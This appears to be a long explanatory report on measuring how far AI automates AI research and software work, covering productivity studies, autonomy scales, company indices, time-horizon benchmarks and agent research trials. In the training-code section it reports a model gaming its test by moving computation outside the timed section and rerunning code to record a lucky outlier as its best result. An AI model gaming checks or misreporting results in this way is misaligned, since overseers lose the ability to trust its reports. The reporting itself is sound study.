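AI can also have very different levels of autonomy when it writes 100% of the code or when a lab runs many agents. Anthropic tries to measure autonomy with the share of Claude Code sessions in which the agent does what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It can still rise, but another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and staff may give newer models different tasks.

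### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and then Claude Code. By the end of the study period, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

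Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI, such as pressure from the target. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. The estimate depends heavily on the details of this comparison.

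| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, relative to before |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no other adjustment | 2.09 times |
| Same developers before and after adoption, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 times |
| As above, with adjustment for anything that affected all staff in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Against only colleagues who had not yet adopted, averaged over the months after adoption | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

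He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The last row uses two methods designed for tools that people adopt at different times, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the gain because they count the steep rise of early 2026 as an effect of the time period instead of AI. That is plausible, since output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI but had roughly doubled after nine months. But developers were not assigned to AI at random, and productive people may use the tools more. The evidence that AI raises output is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

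At the software company, a 90% AI share came with only about twice as many pull requests (M = 2.09, s = 0.9). People wrote about a fifth as many themselves as before, so AI replaced most of their writing as well as adding new pull requests. Anthropic reports a similar share but eight times as much code, measured in lines. The software company's pull requests also grew longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61, but the two increases together would suggest only three to four times as many lines.

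He and colleagues also checked whether developers had gamed the target. Pull requests grew longer, so developers hadn't split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make padding unlikely, but they don't measure what the added code achieved. Some of the additional bug fixes may repair mistakes in AI-written code.

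Token spending, the usual measure of how much work a company gives its models, was an even worse guide to output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring output from the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs coding models.

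Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of changes. Developers reversed merged changes at about the same rate as before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss code that becomes hard to maintain. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without a comment, so a phrase like "approved by engineers" may mean little.

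### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, to find out how much of the coding gain from AI tools reaches the final product. They combined developers' public activity with Microsoft's private records of who used its GitHub Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared their output over the following 30 weeks.

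The table gives output after 21 to 30 weeks, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. Autocomplete tools suggest code as a developer types, and interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer. The last column adds autonomous agents, which work on a task unattended.

| Stage | Autocomplete alone | Interactive agents alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
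| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in code led to a 1.3-fold increase in releases, which are packaged versions ready for users. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain at each stage to the work that people still do between stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. Their model implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so one is a poor substitute for the other. They also found more new apps in four online marketplaces but no increase in total use of new apps.

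The low elasticity also weakens Kwa's estimate of Anthropic's uplift, which took the eightfold rise in code as a sign that the elasticity was above about 0.5. Code on GitHub rose even more, yet the elasticity there was 0.25. The two elasticities describe somewhat different things, but developers can evidently write far more code without it replacing much else.

The release figure is uncertain. The study had to exclude developers who had made no releases before adopting AI, and they were most of the sample. The gain appeared mainly among users of Claude Code (29%), with almost none among users of the other two tools tested separately. The combined figure also omits autonomous agents because they can't release software directly, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Selection may also inflate the results. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23%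 more commits in the long run, probably in part because people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy.

The percentages are averages across developers, so people who write little code count as much as people who write a lot. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. In the paper's data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The most active developers probably resemble engineers at an AI company more closely.

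### Ordinary software firms and AI companies

Like the developers in these studies, AI companies use these tools and are short of reviewers. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude read every proposed change before merging. A test on past claude.ai incidents found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Code output is also rising generally. GitHub received about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate, so a steep rise in code isn't a sign specific to automated AI research.

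The public repositories of AI developers show some of the same strain on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8 points lower. This gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a minority of prolific people. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their work already got less review than most in early 2024, before agents came into use, when the rate was about 50%.

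In other ways, a research lab may gain more from the same tools. A script for an experiment needs no marketing, customers or app store, so it skips several of the stages where Demirer and colleagues saw gains disappear. They also found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI companies have young codebases, and their engineers use new models before the public does.

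Early access to new models matters a lot if the gains from coding agents grow mainly because models improve, but if they grow mainly through practice, an AI company's lead depends more on how long its staff have used agents. Demirer and colleagues found that among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the gain held steady through two versions of Anthropic's Opus model and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. They conclude that better models matter more than practice. At the software company, output grew with each developer's accumulated use, but He and colleagues could not separate this from the effect of new models. An invented model release in August 2025, which they included as a test, seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

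He and his colleagues describe their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company had generous budgets and pushed hard for AI adoption. The results aren't necessarily an upper bound for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose staff have better tools. They also don't show that research at those companies has sped up by a similar amount, since research is limited by the supply of chips for experiments, a bottleneck that most software firms lack.

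### What widespread use can show

Voluntary use is good evidence that a tool is worth having. By 2026, more than 70% of developers in a survey cited by He and colleagues used AI every day, compared with 47% in the 2025 survey cited by Chan and colleagues. Figures from companies that require AI use are weaker evidence. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Even so, AI coding would probably not have spread within AI companies unless the models did a large part of the coding acceptably, since engineers who had to rewrite most of the output would gain little from it.

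Counts of code don't measure who decides what to work on. Anthropic says that people supply the goal and Claude increasingly works out the method, but that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. A line of code counts the same whether the idea it tests is promising or hopeless, and whether a person or an agent thought of the experiment. If agents began choosing experiments, the share of AI-written code at Anthropic might not change.

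The counts also don't show whether research is faster. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's services a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes didn't save four years of anyone's time. They made the company's services more reliable, but did not necessarily bring its next model closer. Companies could make their counts much more useful by separating code for training and experiments from code for products, and by recording how often AI both proposed and wrote a change.

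## Ratings and logs of the research tasks AI carries out

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the research work itself, which come closer than counts of code to showing how much of it agents do on their own. Anthropic rated how much of its research work Claude did, and OpenAI checked how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for this kind of measure in general, because benchmarks mostly track what is easy to score, and assessing real work requires giving up some rigour to judge how well AI does the tasks people regularly do.

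### Epoch AI's six levels

Economists who study automation often break jobs into tasks with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) found it too coarse for AI companies. For example, one task O\*NET lists for research scientists in computing is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI made its own list with six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If AI would plausibly automate two parts of a task at very different times, Epoch AI listed them separately. It also divided tasks more finely where the work takes judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

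The table gives Epoch AI's definition of each level. The examples are invented and all involve the same task, finding out why a training run has started to go wrong.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault herself |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy for looking things up or polishing text, but the work doesn't change | She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar warning means |
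| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything | AI plots the run's measurements and lists possible causes, and she tests each one |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | She tells an agent to check the data, then the hardware, and chooses the repair |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks an agent to find and fix the fault, redirects it once and approves the repair |
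| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the problem, repairs the run and restarts it before anyone looks |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Two people could easily disagree about whether the engineer who redirected the agent once was correcting it (AL4) or directing it closely (AL3). Epoch AI also warns that a list based on how people work now may become a poor guide. For example, AI systems might not need to write summaries for one another, or might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

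### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which applies this scale to Anthropic's own research. According to Mint, the company examined records of its staff's work, including Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from AL0 to AL5, then calculated the share of work at each level.

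Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

"Leads" may suggest more independence than the definition requires, since at AL4 a person still decides what to ask for and approves the result. Business Today stressed that Anthropic was not claiming Claude could build its own successor. At AL5, as Mint describes it, the system must identify a problem, decide what work is needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. Anthropic's staff don't read most of what its 30,000 agents do, so some small jobs must finish without human attention. The absence of AL5 ratings therefore probably means that Anthropic rated the larger projects these jobs belong to.

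The choice of records could bias the ratings in either direction. A researcher who works out an idea on a walk leaves no trace in Slack, while an agent's work may leave a detailed one, which would make Claude's share look too large. But staff may also use Claude for many things they never mention to colleagues, which would make its share look too small.

Claude, as the rater, could also be too generous about work that another copy of Claude did. Anthropic lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a difficulty, along with the lack of a standard method. A constant bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in the records might. If agents began writing more of the status reports during those months, their contribution would have become easier to see even where it hadn't grown. Researchers could test the ratings by scoring a random sample of their own projects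 without seeing Claude's scores. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor metrics such as this one, and they could run the same test.

The share also depends on how a company weights its tasks. Suppose a team does 90 debugging jobs that used to take an hour each and 10 experiments that used to take 30 hours each. If an agent leads all the debugging and none of the experiments, AI leads 90% of the tasks but only 23% of the work measured in hours. An analyst would need to know that another company used the same weights before comparing its figure with Anthropic's 26%.

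Even when the index's weights are fixed, the work it covers changes. Before the index existed, a reader on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a laboratory might complete 100 pieces of work a month, all led by people, then add 35 small experiments that nobody would have run before and let agents lead them. AI would then lead 35 of 135 pieces of work, or 26%, although people would still do everything they did before. The laboratory would probably have gained something, but much less than if AI had taken over a quarter of the original work.

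These objections make the exact percentage unreliable, but biased records and new kinds of work probably couldn't have produced the whole increase unless agents had also become much better at finishing tasks from a short request. The index is good evidence that the way Anthropic's staff work with Claude changed within six months. It is weaker evidence about research speed, because it doesn't record how long the work took or whether the results were good.

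### Extending the line from 1% to 26%

If we use this rise to estimate when AI will lead all the research, the answer depends mostly on the curve we choose. The table extends three simple curves through the same two points, taking February's share as exactly 1%.

| Curve | What continues after August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The share gains 25 points every six months | AI leads everything in early 2028 |
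| Constant doubling | The share doubles about every five and a half weeks | AI leads everything by November 2026 |
| S-curve | The odds that AI leads a piece of work multiply by 35 every six months | AI leads 90% in early 2027 and 99% by mid-2027 |

A straight line fits Anthropic's chart poorly. The chart begins in August 2025, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, so the share of work Claude leads gained less than one point in the first half of the period and about 25 points in the second. Constant doubling can't last beyond November, because the share can't exceed 100 percent. An S-curve is the most natural choice for a share, but it assumes that the remaining work is similar to the work Claude already leads. Slightly better models may lead some of the work below AL4, but some of it may involve choosing research goals, where Anthropic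 says Claude's judgement still has large gaps.

All three curves also stop at AL4. Even if they reached 100%, people would still supervise, correct and approve every piece of work, and by Amdahl's law the time this takes would limit the speedup. No company has published an AL5 trend to extrapolate, because the only reported value is zero. Epoch AI hopes forecasters will eventually extrapolate the share of automated tasks, but points out that they would first need to know which tasks matter for an intelligence explosion.

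Other extrapolations have the same weakness. In November thezvi wrote that a "naive extrapolation" from METR's findings at Anthropic put full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considered superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but criticised people who treat it as the baseline. Thezvi also warned that under exponential growth, a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the predicted date. Two data points, one of them known only as "less than 1%", are a weak basis for estimating that rate.

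### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI published its own account eleven days before Anthropic's. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company has met it. The account defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

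Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself. It also noted that the definition's qualifiers matter a great deal, because they limit it to well-defined tasks that a person directs and that take days rather than months. A system that met the definition could be working at AL3 or AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

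According to OpenAI, by mid-August its median researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of human labour. Neither figure measures how much the agents got done. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown.

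OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories. In January, most of the activity was in code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, and planning takes few. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while a script to test an idea may take thousands of words. The small share for planning is therefore weak evidence that agents have no influence on decisions. More usefully, OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

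One of the better signs, which doesn't depend on tokens or ratings, is a fall in the number of new posts a day on the internal channel where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments report lower attendance, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has absorbed the questions. Better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could explain part of this, but the decline also fits colleagues' reports that agents are very good at troubleshooting. It suggests that AI has taken over a task that used to interrupt both the person asking and the person answering.

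The most direct evidence is how often AI agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of the length groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months of the data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

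An intervention could be a one-line reminder to use a different dataset or a complete change of plan, and the figure counts both the same way. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may make the agents look better than they are, since METR found that they do best where progress is easy to check. The results support OpenAI's claim that agents carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". They are weaker evidence about tasks that take a few days, because even eight hours is only one working day.

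### Naam's argument from the company logs

The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. Google had meanwhile published a similar chart covering a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI updated its figures in November with a longer series and a revised method. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

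METR's benchmark gave much longer task lengths, with Claude Mythos Preview reaching about four hours at the same 80% success rate. Naam estimated the figure for newer models with a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times the real task length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. *AI 2027* forecast in 2025 that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, which was more than 100 times too long.

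Naam's multiples imply benchmark horizons of almost nine hours for OpenAI's model and just over six for Google's. Both exceed the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, so part of the gap comes from the rule of thumb rather than a test. Using METR's four hours instead would make the gap 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google, though Mythos Preview is neither company's model.

Part of the remaining difference arises because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to only three to four times. Naam acknowledges that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters knew about this problem, but he argues that the gap is much larger than they allowed for.

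Some failures in the logs also have nothing to do with the model's ability. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and the tools an agent uses can break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for this, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Google's nine minutes apparently includes no such adjustment. The table illustrates the effect with an invented agent whose odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. On tasks that can be done, it succeeds half the time at four hours and 80% of the time at one hour. The table then adds a share of requests that no agent could complete.

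| Impossible requests | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | Not reached at any length |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the 50% length falls by less than a third, while the 80% length falls by three-quarters. An 80% length estimated from messy logs is therefore easily distorted. Errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect, because some tasks that the classifier labels as ten minutes will take hours. METR's benchmark avoids most of these problems by using tasks that people have shown to be possible and measuring their length by how long people take.

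Naam's comparison favors AI in one respect, however. *AI 2027* and the benchmark concern what a model can do alone, but OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people intervened. The corresponding task length for unassisted work would be shorter than 16 minutes.

Naam's claim about growth needs more caution than his claim about the level. He finds that OpenAI's 80% length grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, but OpenAI was restricting its strongest models during those months. It shut down the service used for training on 20 July and restored it with tighter limits, and from 7 August it required Astra to run in higher-security environments. Use of Astra for reinforcement learning experiments fell by 59% the following week. These months may therefore not reflect the normal trend, though OpenAI doesn't report how much the limits affected the coding agents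 that researchers used every day.

Changes in what researchers ask for could also hide progress. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If researchers gave agents only well-defined one-hour tasks in January but also delegated vague ones by October, the success rate for one-hour tasks could stay flat even if the agents had improved considerably. A benchmark avoids this problem by using the same tasks each time, but it leaves out the vague ones. The best test would be to rerun January's requests with October's agents.

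Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used Naam's chart against a critic who had cited rapid growth on METR's benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index as evidence for short AI timelines. On the other side of the dispute, thezvi relied on METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. The two sets of evidence are compatible, because models can improve at twice the old rate and still be unreliable on long, vague requests. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, an omission he called irresponsible.

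Naam has shown that benchmark horizons are a poor estimate of how long an agent can be trusted to work on real requests. But differences in timing, impossible requests and the choice of tasks could account for much of the 33-fold or 41-fold gap, so his results don't establish that the whole gap is due to the models' shortcomings.

### Why ratings and logs disagree

Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, while agents at OpenAI and Google are reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. Differences between the companies may explain some of this gap, but the two measures would give different results even for one team. Suppose a team gives agents ten six-hour tasks. The agents complete two alone, three after a single correction and two under close direction throughout, and they fail at the other three.

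Under Anthropic's method, the two unassisted tasks and the three with a single correction would be rated AL4 or above, so AI would lead 50% of the work. A log of successes, like OpenAI's, would give 70%. People would have intervened in five of the seven successful tasks, which fits OpenAI's finding of more than half. Counting only unassisted tasks would give 20%, and all three percentages would be correct.

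Data from Anthropic's customers suggest that Claude can handle longer tasks when people supervise it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reported on an analysis of a million chats with Claude and a million requests that developers' programs sent to it in November 2025. Claude succeeded on about 60% of the programs' requests that would have taken a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would have taken more than five hours. Its success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about three and a half hours. In the chats, where users could correct Claude and try again, Anthropic estimated that the rate would not fall to 50% until about 19 hours. People probably brought different tasks to the chats, and Claude judged the results, so supervision may not account for the whole difference.

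The same data suggest that the choice of success rate matters more than the choice between a benchmark and real work. At 50% success, the three and a half hours for real requests is close to the three hours that METR's benchmark gave for GPT-5, a leading model of the time, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But since even tasks under an hour succeeded only 60% of the time, the task length at which customers' requests succeeded 80% of the time must have been well below an hour. Lee's explanation for such failures is that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while a workplace task often depends on other tasks and other people, and its goal may change along the way.

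Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to drawing any conclusions from a 50% success rate. He argued that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a 50% threshold does not address. Whether this objection matters depends on who checks the work. Suppose a researcher can describe a four-hour task in ten minutes and check the result in twenty. If the agent succeeds half the time and she does the task herself when it fails, she spends two and a half hours on average instead of four. This makes her 1.6 times as fast, provided she can recognise a failure in twenty minutes.

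When nobody checks the intermediate results, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes a project of five steps, each dependent on the one before, only 33% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 77% of the time, and at 50% only 3%. Uplift can therefore be large when people check the work, even if agents can reliably complete only short tasks, but work at AL5 needs much higher reliability, or agents that can find and repair their own mistakes.

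## Experiments on AI research skill, and what staff say about their own speed

Ratings and logs cover work that a company already gives to its agents. A developer can test a model working alone as soon as training ends, which can be months earlier. Staff surveys and trials that time people with and without AI come later, but they are closer to measuring uplift.

### The training-code task

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The company fixes the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also lists speedups of 16.5 times for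 Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

The multiples exaggerate how much time the later gains save. If the original code takes 100 minutes, a 4-fold speed-up cuts that to 25 minutes, a 34-fold one to just under 3 and a 52-fold one to just under 2. The last step saves about a minute, though it may have been harder to find than all the others. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The company gives more weight to comparisons between models, and between models and a person, on the same code. But the human figure covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week.

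Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it running. In a related task, speeding up a low-level routine, Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, so the better scaffold raised the score about as much as a new generation of model did. Mythos Preview also cheated in ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In some attempts at the training-code task, it moved the computation outside the timed section, and Anthropic excluded those attempts.

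Anthropic had used these tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Recent models pass every task except one that involves building a compiler, so the suite can no longer serve that purpose. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, it relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. It published some of the failures behind that judgement. In one optimisation job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky timing, and then recorded an outlier as its new best result. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still rated its model well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

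### Why time horizons ran out of tasks

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic, citing METR's measure, reports an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time had shortened from about seven months to about four. METR could only put the horizon of Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours.

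METR has too few long tasks. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but according to its progress report for that winter, the new version was already nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, METR has to extend the curve beyond the tasks that support it, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of eight hours each, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. If it completes 12 of them, its horizon is 12 hours. If it completes 14, its horizon is about 19 hours, and if it completes 16, 32 hours. Luck on two tasks can change the estimate by more than half. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

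Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. Timing three people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, and if horizons double every four months, the new tasks could be too short to measure the best models within a year. A horizon also covers only tasks that METR can score cheaply. METR accepts that benchmarks may overstate what models can do in ordinary work, and the logs from OpenAI and Google suggest that they do.

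### Research without a fixed target

The training-code task gives the model a goal and a score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents a less restricted task, an open problem in AI safety about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

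Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than a researcher. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

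The researcher's choices at these moments were unusually easy to beat, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Nobody has published the real proportions, but if one moment in ten were a detour and the rest were strong choices, Mythos Preview's suggestion would win about 24% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both were measured on the same moments.

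An outside partner tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning task. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. They also reported that the model was poor at judging its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task had a clear signal of success and quick feedback, which most AI research lacks.

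### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score altogether. Earlier projects had submitted AI-written papers to conference reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice had two committees review the same submissions, and found that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

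Kirgis and colleagues instead obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the main question of each paper without its findings, then asked original authors to review the agent's work. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and full web access.

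The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them too quickly and retreated to weaker claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered and dropped six approaches within 14 hours. With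 110 hours left before the original deadline, it began arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

A second AI system reviewed the agents' drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. Many of its objections matched those the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the design, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise a good one.

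Some of the test's conditions may have put the agents at a disadvantage. The scaffold bug reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each time the agent lost some of its memory of the work. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To partly address the scaffold problem, they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tool, Codex. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but it also failed to contribute anything new. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

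Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models existed at the time. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. No person attempted the same questions in six days, so the experiment compares the agents with a conference's standards, not with a researcher given the same amount of time.

How much the rejections matter depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Anthropic argues that new paradigms arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents that can do only the engineering could still speed up most of the work, provided people choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Their result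 is strong evidence against AL5 for work like theirs, at least with the models of mid-2026, but it has little bearing on uplift, because a researcher who checked on the agent each morning might have told it to drop the artificial data on the second day.

### Timing developers with and without AI

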